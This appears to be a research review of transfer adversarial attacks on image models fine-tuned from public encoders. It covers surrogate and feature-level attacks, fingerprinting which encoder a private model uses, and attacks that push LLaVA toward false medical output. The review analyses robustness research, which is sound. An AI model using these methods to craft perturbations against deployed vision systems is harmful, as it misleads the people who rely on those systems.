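An attacker can guess the private model's dataset and training method, fine-tune a surrogate to match, and attack that instead of the public encoder. Arakelyan and colleagues ran a very large test of this approach and found that it mostly didn't help. Perturbations made on the public encoder itself transferred better than those made on nearly all the fine-tuned surrogates.

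### 352 models and the "unit of release"

The study used 21 public encoders, all pretrained without human labels, and fine-tuned each on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, images of 102 kinds of flower, and images of 37 breeds of cat and dog. Each dataset was used with two tuning modes (train everything, or train only the new head) and two head depths (one layer or three), which makes 16 models per encoder and 336 in all. The paper reports 352 models, and the other 16 are probably a second set built from a single encoder for a separate test, described below.

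Each model served in turn as the target, with the other 15 models from the same encoder as surrogates. This gives 5,040 target-surrogate pairs. The paper reports about 20,000 comparisons, which would be consistent with four attack settings per pair. The attacks were PGD and the single-step FGSM, and the main results come from PGD with four times the usual number of steps.

To keep track of what each attacker knows, the paper describes each model by a list of its ingredients. In simplified notation, the list is

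$$M = (D,\; W,\; B,\; T,\; Z),$$

where $D$ is the fine-tuning dataset, $W$ the final weights, $B$ the encoder with its public weights, $T$ the tuning mode and $Z$ the head depth. The "unit of release" $R$ is the same list with an asterisk for anything the attacker doesn't know.

| What the attacker knows | Unit of release |
|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | $R = (D, W, B, T, Z)$ |
| The encoder, dataset and tuning mode | $R = (D, *, B, T, *)$ |
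| Only the encoder | $R = (*, *, B, *, *)$ |
| Nothing (black-box) | $R = (*, *, *, *, *)$ |

The experiments represent an attacker who doesn't know a detail by using a surrogate that has it wrong. Of the 15 surrogates for any target, one differs from it only in tuning mode, one only in head depth and three only in dataset, while the other ten differ in two or three of these. The study therefore measures how much a wrong guess weakens the attack. Not knowing a detail weakens it less, because an attacker can guess correctly by chance. With two tuning modes, for example, a random guess is right half the time.

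### Which details matter

Transfer fell most when the attacker was wrong about the tuning mode, less when wrong about the dataset, and least when wrong about the head depth. The order was the same for targeted and untargeted attacks.

The averages combine two kinds of target that gave very different results. When the target's encoder was frozen, attacks from surrogates succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks. When the owner had trained all the weights, attacks from surrogates were much weaker, and it made almost no difference which details the surrogate shared with the target.

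If the details hardly matter for fully fine-tuned targets, then guessing the wrong tuning mode must weaken the attack mostly when the target's encoder is frozen and the surrogate is fully fine-tuned, because the surrogate's encoder has moved away from the public weights. An attacker could avoid that mistake by always freezing the surrogate's encoder. Knowing the target's tuning mode would then mostly help the attacker predict whether the attack will succeed, and wouldn't change how to build it.

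The backbone attack, which only turns the encoder's output features away from their direction for the clean image, did better than attacks using almost every surrogate, whatever the target's tuning mode, dataset or head depth. The two attacks differ in method as well as in what the attacker knows, so this doesn't mean that extra knowledge hurts an attacker, who can always ignore it. The surrogate attack uses a classification loss, which moves an image across the surrogate's own class boundaries, and a surrogate trained on flowers, for example, has no boundary between cats and dogs. The backbone attack disturbs features that any head on that encoder has to use.

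A surrogate with a frozen encoder contains exactly the public encoder, so the backbone attack's advantage over attacks using that surrogate can come only from its loss function. The study didn't test the same feature loss on the fully fine-tuned surrogates, which would show whether their changed encoders help an attacker.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a frozen DINOv2, a much newer encoder. Attacks computed through a task's head damaged that task the most, so knowing the head helps, but they transferred poorly to other tasks. An attack on the features alone damaged both classification and segmentation.

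*From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also provides supporting evidence, from attacks on systems that find actions in videos. The attacks used only the public VideoMAE encoder and no knowledge of the task. A basic feature attack cut the mean average precision of three detectors with frozen encoders from about 50 to between 6.9 and 8.3. The score of a fourth detector, which fine-tunes the encoder, fell from 53.2 to 21.1. A stronger version of the attack brought the first three scores below 0.5 and the fourth to 4.1. As expected, the attacks did less damage to the detector with the fine-tuned encoder, but that detector also has a different design, so the gap isn't purely an effect of fine-tuning.

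### The encoder alone against the full recipe

The main comparisons leave out the case where an attacker gets every fine-tuning detail right and lacks only the final weights. Arakelyan and colleagues tested this case on one encoder, a ResNet-50 pretrained with SwAV, a method that groups similar images into clusters. They fine-tuned two sets of models from it, one as targets and the other as surrogates. Both sets used the same datasets, tuning modes and head depths but different batch sizes, so each target had a matching surrogate with different weights.

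On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as the attack from the matching surrogate, though the differences were marginal on the flower and pet datasets. The paper concludes that having the encoder's weights is equivalent to knowing everything except the target's weights.

Both sets of models came from the same SwAV encoder, so the attacker with the "full recipe" also had the encoder's weights. The test therefore compares having the encoder alone with having both the encoder and the recipe, and the results suggest that the recipe adds little. The test doesn't measure how much the recipe would help an attacker without the encoder. Measuring that would require surrogates that start from a different encoder or from random weights.

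### Certainty and shifts in the output

The study also examined how perturbations change the model's predicted probabilities, as well as whether its top answer is wrong. One measure was entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads probability across classes. An analysis of variance tested how entropy varied with the properties of the target and the surrogate. Its F-statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and is around 1 when the grouping makes no difference.

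| Property | F, clean images | F, perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Target's tuning mode | 0.00 | 1,238.7 |
| Surrogate's tuning mode | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Target's dataset | 2,812.25 | 1,184.1 |
| Surrogate's dataset | 8.31 | 5.0 |
| Target's head depth | 5.64 | 0.36 |
| Surrogate's head depth | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Frozen and fully fine-tuned models have about the same confidence in their predictions on clean images, but their confidence differs greatly on perturbed images. This fits the finding that the attacks affect the two kinds of model differently.

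The paper also suggests that knowing the tuning mode and dataset helps an attacker but makes the adversarial images easier to detect. The table doesn't support this, because the large values are all for the target and those for the attacker's choices are very small. Any benefit from this knowledge would depend on whether the surrogate matches the target, and these tests don't include that factor.

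Even the F-values for the surrogate's dataset may not reflect a real effect. A surrogate can't affect the target's output on clean images, yet the F-value for clean images is 8.31. Because no model attacks itself, surrogates are paired slightly less often with targets trained on their own dataset than with targets trained on another. With 20,000 comparisons, that imbalance alone would produce F-values of roughly 9 on clean images and 5 on perturbed ones. The paper also reports p-values of 0 for head depth alongside F-values of 0.36 and 0.00, which must be a mistake.

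The other measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the target's probabilities on the clean image, $p$, and on the perturbed one, $q$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With base-2 logarithms, Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no class in common. JS gave the same order of importance, with tuning mode first, then dataset, then head depth. On average, though, the backbone attack and some surrogates with the wrong dataset or head depth shifted the probabilities more than white-box attacks did.

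The paper calls these attacks more disruptive than white-box ones, but a large shift in a model's output doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer. Suppose a two-class model's probabilities move from 95% and 5% to 55% and 45%. The divergence is 0.17, but the answer stays the same. If they move from 52% and 48% to 48% and 52%, the answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.001. A white-box attack that uses a classification loss lowers the probability of the correct class rather than maximising this divergence, so it can fool the model more often while shifting its output less.

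### Weak points in the comparison

The paper says that its attacks beat "strong" black-box methods with sizeable query budgets. The method it tested was Square Attack, which tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help. Square Attack was given ten queries per image, although the paper says such methods need between 1,000 and 100,000. The study therefore gives no reason to think that a public encoder is more useful than a realistic number of queries. This doesn't affect the comparisons among surrogates, the bare encoder and white-box attacks, which don't involve this baseline.

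The main results appear only in charts, mostly as the difference between white-box success and transfer success. This has one advantage: errors the model makes on clean images count in both rates, so they cancel out. But a ten-point gap could mean 95% against 85%, or 40% against 30%. The order of importance survives this problem, while any claim about how often the attacks succeed needs the absolute rates. An appendix gives average transfer rates for each encoder and dataset. Five of the encoders learned by adding colour to greyscale pictures, and it helps to separate them from the rest:

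| Dataset | Five colourisation encoders | Other 16 encoders | Chance-level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.5% | 74.2% | 99% |
| Flowers | 25.4% | 30.0% | about 99% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 50.0% | 46.5% | about 97% |

The colourisation models are practically at chance on the two CIFAR datasets. The paper gives no clean accuracy, so they may have been failing before the attack. If so, knowing the fine-tuning details could not have helped the attacker, and including these models in the averages would make every detail look less important than it is. The flower results are also odd, because three colourisation encoders with two different architectures have exactly the same rate, 24.91%. Models that are nearly always wrong on CIFAR-100 are apparently right about three quarters of the time on 102 kinds of flower under attack. These averages are a poor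 guide to how vulnerable any particular encoder is.

Many of the encoders are also old. Eleven of the 21 were trained to colourise pictures or solve jigsaw puzzles made from them, and six use AlexNet, a design from 2012. Only two are vision transformers, and there is no CLIP, MAE or supervised encoder. The DINOv2 and VideoMAE results suggest that bare-encoder attacks also succeed on newer networks. The ranking of tuning mode, dataset and head depth has less support, since nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on current encoders. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (Arakelyan, 2024) reports the same ranking, but it is a doctoral thesis containing the same study.

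### Finding out which encoder a model uses

All these attackers know which encoder the target came from, which is sometimes easy to guess. In 2018, Wang and colleagues found that Google's tutorial for its cloud service used the InceptionV3 encoder to build a flower classifier, retraining only the last layer by default.

An attacker can also check a guess about which encoder a private model uses. If only the last layer is new, its scores are $W f(x) + b$, where $f(x)$ is the encoder's features. The attacker uses a candidate encoder to make an image whose features are all close to zero. If the private model contains that encoder, $W f(x)$ nearly vanishes and leaves only the constants $b$, which turn out to be almost equal across classes. The attacker therefore measures how unequal the outputs are, using the Gini coefficient, and a low value suggests that the guess is right.

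Across seven private models, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right encoder and at least 0.443 for the wrong ones. The method also distinguished between two releases of InceptionV3 with different weights. It identified the encoder behind the model from Google's tutorial, and the attack that followed succeeded 96.5% of the time. It failed on models with more retrained layers, where the coefficient never fell below 0.839.

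This test needs the model's output probabilities, which a service may hide. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, needed only the predicted label. For each candidate encoder, they paired ordinary photographs with synthetic images computed to look different but have nearly the same features in that encoder. A private model built on that encoder should usually give both images in a pair the same label. They chose the candidate with the most matching pairs, or concluded that the model used none of the candidates if that share of matches was below a threshold.

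With seven candidate encoders and 100 pairs for each, the method identified the encoder of all 126 models with frozen encoders. This takes 1,400 queries, made only once per target, but 50 pairs per candidate were also enough. The method was less reliable when none of the candidates was correct. It wrongly named a candidate for 5 of 18 models built on other encoders and for 5 of 36 models trained from scratch.

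Identification accuracy tended to fall as the owner retrained more of the encoder. This was especially true of networks with batch normalisation, whose layers keep running averages of their inputs and update them on the new data. Identification therefore works best on the models that are also easiest to attack, and a clear match suggests that the encoder has changed little.

In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker can't see the candidate encoders' weights either and can only pay to query the encoders with images. Preparing the test images took about a million queries per candidate, at an estimated cost of up to $100. The method identified the right encoder for 16 of 18 image classifiers, all with frozen encoders, and gave no answer for the other two. When they removed the right encoder from the candidate list for six CIFAR-10 classifiers,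 the method named a wrong encoder for one of them.

Some of the 16 successes rest on very little evidence. The method picks out a candidate if its score is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average. If one of six candidates has a single match among its 50 test images and the others have none, its score is 2.04 standard deviations above the average, the highest value possible with six candidates. The method identified CLIP in a classifier of food dishes from a single match like this.

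Fu and colleagues also correctly identified which of seven candidate CLIP encoders is used in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They then used that encoder's public weights to make images that look like harmless mosaics but cause LLaVA to output false medical information.

More direct access doesn't always make identification easier. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compared how similarly encoders represent the same images to look for the parents of eight modified encoders, and found the right parent for four. Copies stored at lower numerical precision were easy to trace, but the method matched descendants of EfficientNet-B0 to a different architecture. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that existing methods that compare the weights of language models do much worse on models that combine a language model with an image encoder, because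 the combined model's behaviour also depends on the encoder and the layers that connect the two.

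## How does the pretraining method change what is inherited?

The pretraining method strongly affects which attack works best, but has much less effect on whether any attack works. A universal pattern aimed at the first layer fools nearly every model fine-tuned from an MAE encoder but does little to models fine-tuned from DINO. An attack on a middle layer does more damage to the DINO models than to the MAE ones. A ranking of pretraining methods by vulnerability therefore tends to hold for only one kind of attack.

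### One universal attack on five encoders

Ban and Dong fine-tuned each of five public encoders on ten datasets and let attacks change images by up to 0.05. The table gives the average success rate of the strongest version of their universal pattern, PAP, next to the range for eight older attacks.

| Encoder | Network | PAP | Older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLRv2 | ResNet-101 | 72.2% | 40.3% to 59.3% |
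| SimCLRv2 | ResNet-50 | 77.8% | 43.9% to 69.3% |
| MoCo | ResNet-50 | 59.7% | 38.6% to 54.3% |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 | 93.6% | 73.6% to 89.1% |
| MAE | Vision transformer | 95.3% | 22.6% to 77.7% |

Each of these rates is the best of several checkpoints, so they slightly overstate the attack's success. Errors on clean images don't explain the gap between MAE and SimCLRv2, because the clean error is between 12% and 14% for all three sets of models. But the MAE encoder is a transformer and the SimCLRv2 encoders are convolutional networks, so the gap could come from the architecture, the pretraining method or both.

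The three ResNet-50 encoders make a better comparison, and their success rates differ by up to 34 points. MoCo and SimCLRv2 are 18 points apart although both are contrastive and both learned from ImageNet, so an attacker can't infer much from knowing that an encoder is contrastive. The CLIP result is harder to interpret because CLIP learned from captioned web images and uses a slightly modified ResNet-50. Ban and Dong also give no clean accuracy for the CLIP models, and even the weakest attack on them succeeded more often than PAP did on MoCo, so they may have been poor classifiers before any attack.

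One of the older attacks, ASV, looks for the pattern that a hidden layer reacts to most strongly. Its average success rate was 22.6% on the MAE models and between 43.8% and 88.8% on the others. MAE is therefore the safest of the five encoders against ASV, but it is the most vulnerable to PAP.

The results for single datasets are less reliable than the averages because some columns seem to be mislabelled. In the CLIP results, eight of eleven attacks have a success rate of exactly 80.41% in the CIFAR-100 column. A classifier that gives every image the same label would be wrong 99% of the time on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a classifier that always answers "1" is wrong 80.41% of the time, so the column probably belongs to SVHN.

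### Three pretraining methods on one architecture

Zheng and colleagues kept the architecture fixed. They took three base-sized vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and fully fine-tuned them on ten datasets. PAP attacks the first layer with one pattern for all images, NRDM distorts layer 8 separately for each image, and their own DTA chooses the layers for each image.

| | MAE | DINO | AugReg (supervised) |
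|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 17.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Error with PAP | 94.7% | 23.0% | 34.4% |
| Error with NRDM | 71.4% | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| Error with DTA | 94.8% | 88.1% | 96.4% |

MAE is by far the most vulnerable of the three to PAP and the least vulnerable to NRDM, so inferring its vulnerability to one attack from its vulnerability to the other would give the wrong answer.

On nine of the ten datasets, MAE's error under PAP is within about a third of a percentage point of the error from giving every image the same label. The exception is a dataset of textures. The nearly identical averages for PAP and DTA therefore don't show that the two attacks are equally strong on MAE.

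The pretraining method makes little difference on most tasks when the attack can choose its layers, as DTA can. On eight of the ten datasets, DTA's average is 96.2% for DINO, 96.7% for MAE and 97.8% for AugReg. DINO looks somewhat safer than the others overall only because of the remaining two, CIFAR-10 (74.8%) and SVHN (37.1%).

The ranking of the encoders also changes with the fine-tuning method. PAP does worse on DINO than on AugReg after full fine-tuning, but better after LoRA (48.7% against 45.6%) and AdaptFormer (56.7% against 47.8%). So DINO's resistance to the first-layer pattern depends partly on the user retraining the encoder.

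### Where each encoder is weakest

Zheng and colleagues attacked each layer of the three public encoders in turn, using CIFAR-10 images, and measured how far the similarity between clean and perturbed tokens fell. It fell most in layers 1 to 3 of MAE, 7 to 9 of DINO, and 11 and 12 of AugReg. This fits the results for PAP and NRDM. PAP attacks the first layer, where MAE is weak, while layer 8 is in DINO's weak region.

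They suggest that MAE depends on its early layers because it learned to reconstruct pictures, and its later layers build the reconstruction from those early features. DINO and AugReg learn to group similar pictures, which would make their later layers more important. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. They also propose that older, supervised encoders are weak in the middle and late layers, and newer, self-supervised ones in the early layers. Their own results don't fit that trend well, because DINO is self-supervised but weakest in the middle layers.

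The layer that is easiest to disturb in the public encoder isn't always the best one to attack. For AugReg, the similarity fell furthest in the last two layers, but attacks on fully fine-tuned models succeeded more often when they targeted the middle layers. Fine-tuning probably changes the last layers most, so attacks on them transfer less well.

Cosine similarity is also an imperfect way to compare layers. Pulfer and colleagues point out that the features of some encoders aren't centred on zero, and their attack subtracts the average feature vector before computing the cosine. Suppose every token in a layer is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two tokens with unrelated individual parts then have a cosine of 0.9. If an attack reverses the individual part completely, the cosine between the clean and perturbed tokens is

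$$\frac{3^2 - 1^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.8.$$

Subtracting the shared vector would make the cosine −1. Zheng and colleagues don't centre the tokens, so a layer with a large shared component could look resistant even when an attack has destroyed most of the information about the image. This wouldn't affect the success rates on fine-tuned models, which show the same contrast between MAE and the other two encoders.

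### Larger encoders

Zheng and colleagues also fully fine-tuned small, base and large AugReg transformers on four datasets. DTA's average success rate was 93.1% on the small models, 88.3% on the base ones and 75.3% on the large ones, which suggests that vulnerability falls steadily with size.

The base-sized rates don't match the main results, though. The PAP rates for the base model are identical to those for DINO in the main comparison, not AugReg, and the DTA rates match none of the three encoders. Replacing both with the AugReg rates from the main comparison changes the pattern:

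| Attack | Small | Base, as printed | Base, from the main results | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 93.1% | 88.3% | 95.1% | 75.3% |
| NRDM | 74.4% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| PAP | 16.8% | 20.7% | 35.3% | 4.8% |

With these replacements, the base model is the most vulnerable to all three attacks. The large model is still the least vulnerable. Its average error under PAP is lower than the base model's 7.0% clean error on the same four datasets, so the universal pattern probably has almost no effect on it. There is only one model of each size, and all three use the same pretraining method.

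Larger encoders were slightly more robust in an image-retrieval test by Pulfer and colleagues, who attacked frozen DINOv2 encoders. The attack cut mean average precision on the easiest queries from 82.1 to 0.6 for the smallest encoder (21 million parameters) and from 85.2 to 7.4 for the largest (1.1 billion), so retrieval failed almost completely with both.

### Contrastive, clustering and other self-supervised methods

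Zhou and colleagues tested AdvEncoder on fourteen pretraining methods, all with the same small network, a ResNet-18. They took public encoders pretrained on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and attacked classifiers for four downstream datasets. Twelve of the methods belong to four families. Negative-free methods resemble contrastive ones but don't push the features of different pictures apart. Clustering methods sort pictures into groups, and redundancy-reduction methods train the numbers in the feature vector to be uncorrelated with each other. Averaging the published rates by family gives:

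| Family | Perturbation, CIFAR-10 encoders | Patch, CIFAR-10 encoders | Perturbation, ImageNet encoders | Patch, ImageNet encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (MoCo v2+, MoCo v3, SimCLR) | 66.8% | 91.8% | 71.8% | 93.6% |
| Clustering (DeepCluster v2, DINO, SwAV) | 78.7% | 90.9% | 71.8% | 93.6% |
| Redundancy reduction (Barlow Twins, VICReg, VIbCReg, W-MSE) | 81.7% | 86.4% | 76.8% | 92.9% |
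| Negative-free (BYOL, ReSSL) | 82.6% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 93.5% |

Among encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, contrastive ones are the most resistant to the universal perturbation but the most vulnerable to the patch. The ranking of all four families is exactly reversed between the two attacks. Among ImageNet encoders, the families differ only slightly under the perturbation and hardly at all under the patch.

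Zhou and colleagues conclude that MoCo and SimCLR are relatively robust and that BYOL, NNCLR and SupCon are weaker. This fits the encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 better than those pretrained on ImageNet. SupCon, a contrastive method that uses labels, has the highest average of all fourteen methods after pretraining on CIFAR-10 (88.4%) and the lowest after pretraining on ImageNet (66.9%). The correlation between the two sets of averages across methods is about −0.13, so a method's rank with one pretraining dataset is not a useful predictor of its rank with the other. The rates also include mistakes on clean images, which are probably common when an encoder trained on CIFAR-10's tiny images is used to classify ImageNet images.

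They also ran PAP on six of the ImageNet encoders, with STL10 as the downstream task. DINO had the lowest attack success rate under PAP (30.6%) and the highest under AdvEncoder's perturbation (61.7%). Some patterns recur between studies when the attack stays the same. DINO resisted PAP here as it did in the vision transformers, and PAP worked better on SimCLR than on MoCo, as Ban and Dong also found.

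The targeted attack by Lei and colleagues ranks the pretraining methods in yet another order. They attacked ten encoders, each pretrained with a different method, and kept them frozen. The encoders were again ResNet-18s pretrained on CIFAR-10. They tested three choices of attacker data on each of three downstream tasks. Across these nine combinations, the share of images assigned the threat image's class, averaged over the ten encoders, ranges from 61% to 100%.

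SimCLR had the second-lowest average among the CIFAR-10 encoders under AdvEncoder's perturbation, but it had the highest under the targeted attack, at 99.7% over the nine combinations. W-MSE (79.4%) and MoCo v3 (80.0%) had the lowest averages under the targeted attack.

Most of the variation comes from the attacker's data. The 61% average is for an attacker who trained the generator on CIFAR-10 and attacked a classifier of ten animals, where the rate was 21.2% for MoCo v3 and 98.3% for SupCon. When the attacker trained on the animal pictures instead, MoCo v3's rate rose to 91.2% and the average to 97.7%. So the MoCo v3 encoder isn't especially hard to attack, but a generator trained on it works poorly on pictures unlike those it was trained with.

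Lei and colleagues also repeated the attack after fine-tuning six of the encoders on STL10. Five still had average rates above 99%, while ReSSL's fell from 99.6% to 84.3%. The four encoders they left out, BYOL, MoCo v2+, MoCo v3 and W-MSE, had the lowest rates when frozen, so the attack probably survives fine-tuning less well in general than it did in this test. The attack also works on larger encoders. Against a frozen CLIP vision transformer, the rate was above 97% in eight of the nine combinations and 67.7% in the other.

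White-box tests suggest more stable differences between pretraining methods. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) directly attacked eight ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet, seven self-supervised and one supervised. MoCo v3 was the most robust, with an average accuracy under attack of 40.5% on ImageNet and 40.3% after linear probing on other datasets. SimCLR averaged 32.1% and 33.0%. Across the eight encoders, the correlation between these two measures is about 0.84. For linear probes, such white-box results are also a rough guide to how well attacks transfer.

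On ImageNet, Çağatan and colleagues found that SimCLR, SwAV and DINO all had slightly lower average accuracy under attack than the supervised network's 34.5%, which doesn't quite support their description of self-supervised encoders as consistently more robust. After linear probing, all seven self-supervised encoders did better than the supervised one. The gap narrowed considerably when they also fine-tuned the encoders, and it disappeared for object detection and segmentation. The effect of architecture depended on the pretraining method. MoCo v3 was less robust as a vision transformer than as a ResNet, while DINO was more robust, so the ranking of ResNets doesn't necessarily hold for transformers.

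### Do non-robust features carry over between pretraining methods?

One explanation for inherited vulnerability is that fine-tuned models keep non-robust features, which are fragile but help with classification. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that different pretraining methods mostly don't find the same non-robust features, which suggests that these features are not a property of the images themselves.

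Their test starts with a trained network and a picture from some class, say a ship. They change an unrelated picture, perhaps of a frog, very slightly until the network gives it features similar to the ship's. The result still looks like a frog, but they label it "ship" in the new dataset. Only the tiny changes connect the image to its label, so a second network that learns to recognise real ships from such data must have learned from the non-robust features.

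They then trained new networks on this data with four methods: supervised learning, contrastive learning, masked-image reconstruction and diffusion, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They used a linear classifier on top of each network to measure how useful its features were for real images. When the non-robust features came from a supervised CIFAR-10 network, contrastive learning reached 43% of the accuracy it gets with ordinary images, and the worst of the four methods reached 31%. With robust features, taken from a network trained to resist attacks, every method reached at least 79%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, non-robust features gave supervised learning 65% of its normal accuracy and diffusion 14%.

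The same happened when the features came from self-supervised networks. In this version, Li, Wang and colleagues started from random noise instead of unrelated pictures. The table gives accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would give 10%.

| Source of the non-robust features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
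| Masked-image | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

The contrastive row is the clearest, with 60% accuracy for a second contrastive network and chance level for masked-image reconstruction. The masked-image row is weak evidence because those features were barely useful even to the method they came from. The masked-image and diffusion networks also have different architectures, so the pretraining method isn't the only difference.

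Fine-tuning normally uses labels, so if a self-supervised encoder's fragile features are of little use to supervised learning, full fine-tuning should be less likely to preserve them than those of a supervised encoder. The NRDM results of Zheng and colleagues partly fit this idea. Compared with AdaptFormer, which freezes the original weights, full fine-tuning lowered NRDM's success rate by 19 points for MAE and 12 points for DINO, and raised it by 1 point for the supervised AugReg. But LoRA also gave a low rate on MAE, and three encoders are too few to rule out other causes, such as MAE's weights changing more. Li, Wang and colleagues trained every network from scratch, so their experiment doesn't test inheritance.

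Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between the four methods, although they transferred well between different supervised architectures. An attacker whose encoder used a different pretraining method from the target's would lose most of the advantage. Pulfer and colleagues found that transfer between larger public encoders was also uncommon and hard to predict, though it was more likely when the two encoders differed in size but shared a pretraining method.

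Lei and colleagues report results more favourable to the attacker. They trained each generator on one CIFAR-10 encoder and used it against eight others with different pretraining methods. The average targeted success rate was 81% for the generator trained on SimCLR, 79% for MoCo v2+, 76% for SupCon and 56% for SwAV. Rates for individual pairs of encoders ranged from 3.6% to 99.9%. All of these encoders are ResNet-18s trained on the same pictures, and nearly all of the methods compare altered copies of a picture, so they are more alike than contrastive learning and diffusion are. For a targeted attack to work on an unrelated feature space, the perturbed picture presumably has to contain something that many encoders treat as similar to the threat image.

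Transfer between two encoders can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images built on frozen CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin encoders. Perturbations made on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time and the Swin detector 28% of the time, but those made on CLIP and Swin fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time. The paper attributes this resistance to DINOv2's design, including extra "register" tokens that absorb unusually large activations, but other differences between the encoders could also explain it. Even so, the DINOv2 detector's AUC under attack was only about 0.60 to 0.65, where 1 means perfect separation of real and generated images and 0.5 means guessing.

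### DINOv2, SigLIP and other newer encoders

Most of the encoders in these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier. Pulfer and colleagues provide the best evidence on a newer one, because they attacked DINOv2 both with frozen weights and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. They did the same with MAE and MSN, which learns to match the features of a partly hidden picture to those of another view. The attack used only the public encoder's features. The table gives the accuracy on ten ImageNet classes after the attack.

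| Encoder | Frozen, new head only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

This is also a rare side-by-side test of frozen encoders, LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA was only slightly safer than a frozen encoder, while full fine-tuning removed most of the attack's effect, whichever pretraining method was used. An attack through an ImageNet classification head transferred somewhat better to the fully fine-tuned MAE and MSN models, leaving them with 77.1% and 75.7% accuracy. This label-based attack had an advantage it wouldn't usually have, because the attacker's labels came from the same task as the target's.

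By contrast, Zheng and colleagues' DTA made fully fine-tuned MAE models misclassify about 95% of images. Several differences could contribute to this gap. Pulfer and colleagues limited the average strength of the perturbation, so pixel values typically changed by about 2.6 brightness steps, whereas DTA could change every value by 10. They also fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has more than a million images and may have moved the weights much further than a small downstream dataset would. Finally, their attack targeted the encoder's output, while MAE is most vulnerable in its first layers. Testing an early-layer attack on the same ImageNet models would help separate these explanations.

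The evidence on other recent encoders comes almost entirely from tests that kept the encoder frozen. Pulfer and colleagues attacked SigLIP, Google's image-text encoder, inside PaliGemma, a model that captions images and answers questions about them. PaliGemma's score on a standard captioning measure fell from 131.4 to 16.4, although the attack never used the language model. *Dithering Defense* (2026) also tests SigLIP frozen inside PaliGemma, and tests DINOv2 with lightweight task heads. There seem to be no published transfer tests on fully fine-tuned SigLIP models or on fine-tuned models built from DINOv3.

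## How far do attacks made on CLIP and similar encoders reach?

Many systems use CLIP's image encoder for more than classifying pictures. Because CLIP gives a picture and its description similar vectors, developers can use it to find objects named in words, even kinds of object with no labelled training pictures. An "open-vocabulary" segmentation model takes a list of names and assigns one to every pixel, and an open-vocabulary detector draws a box around each object on its list. Captioning and question-answering systems such as LLaVA pass the encoder's features to a language model, which writes the caption or answer.

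Of these systems, the segmentation models SAN and FC-CLIP keep the encoder frozen, as do LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which describe pictures. The segmentation models CAT-Seg and SED fine-tune it, as does the detector DenseCLIP. All of them add far more than a linear head, and some use features from the encoder's middle layers, so it isn't obvious that a perturbation made on the encoder alone would damage them.

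### One attack on twenty systems

In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) attacked eleven segmentation models, six detectors and three captioning systems, two of which also answer questions. Counting versions with different encoders separately, there were 26 targets. The attacker had only a public CLIP image encoder and no access to the targets.

The attack, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), minimises

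$$L_{\text{PRM}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{p}\cos\big(f_l(x)_p,\; f_l(x')_p\big),$$

where $f_l(x)_p$ is the vector for image patch $p$ at layer $l$, $x$ is the clean picture and $x'$ is the perturbed one. This is the patch-by-patch similarity from Zheng and colleagues' DTA, but summed over all layers instead of selected ones. For a ViT-B/16 encoder, with 12 layers and 197 tokens, the sum has 2,364 terms. Convolutional encoders have no tokens, so the attack uses the vector at each position in the feature map instead.

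The budget is 8 brightness steps. The attacker updates the perturbation 250 times, randomly resizing the picture to between 75% and 125% of its original size, so that the perturbation depends less on the size at which a target model processes the picture.

Attacking every layer helps because the attacker doesn't know which layers a downstream system uses. In a test on seven segmentation models, the average score was 53.0 on clean images. It fell to 19.9 when the attack targeted all layers of the ViT-B/16 encoder, to 26.1 when it targeted only the sixth layer, and to 38.7 when it targeted only the summary token of each layer.

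For each class, the segmentation score is the area where the model's region and the true region overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover. A perfect model scores 100. The table gives the average score over 59 classes for eight of the targets, attacked with perturbations made on two CLIP encoders.

| Target and its encoder | CLIP's weights in the target | Clean | ViT-B/16 surrogate | ConvNeXt-L surrogate |
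|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, ViT-B/16 | Frozen | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
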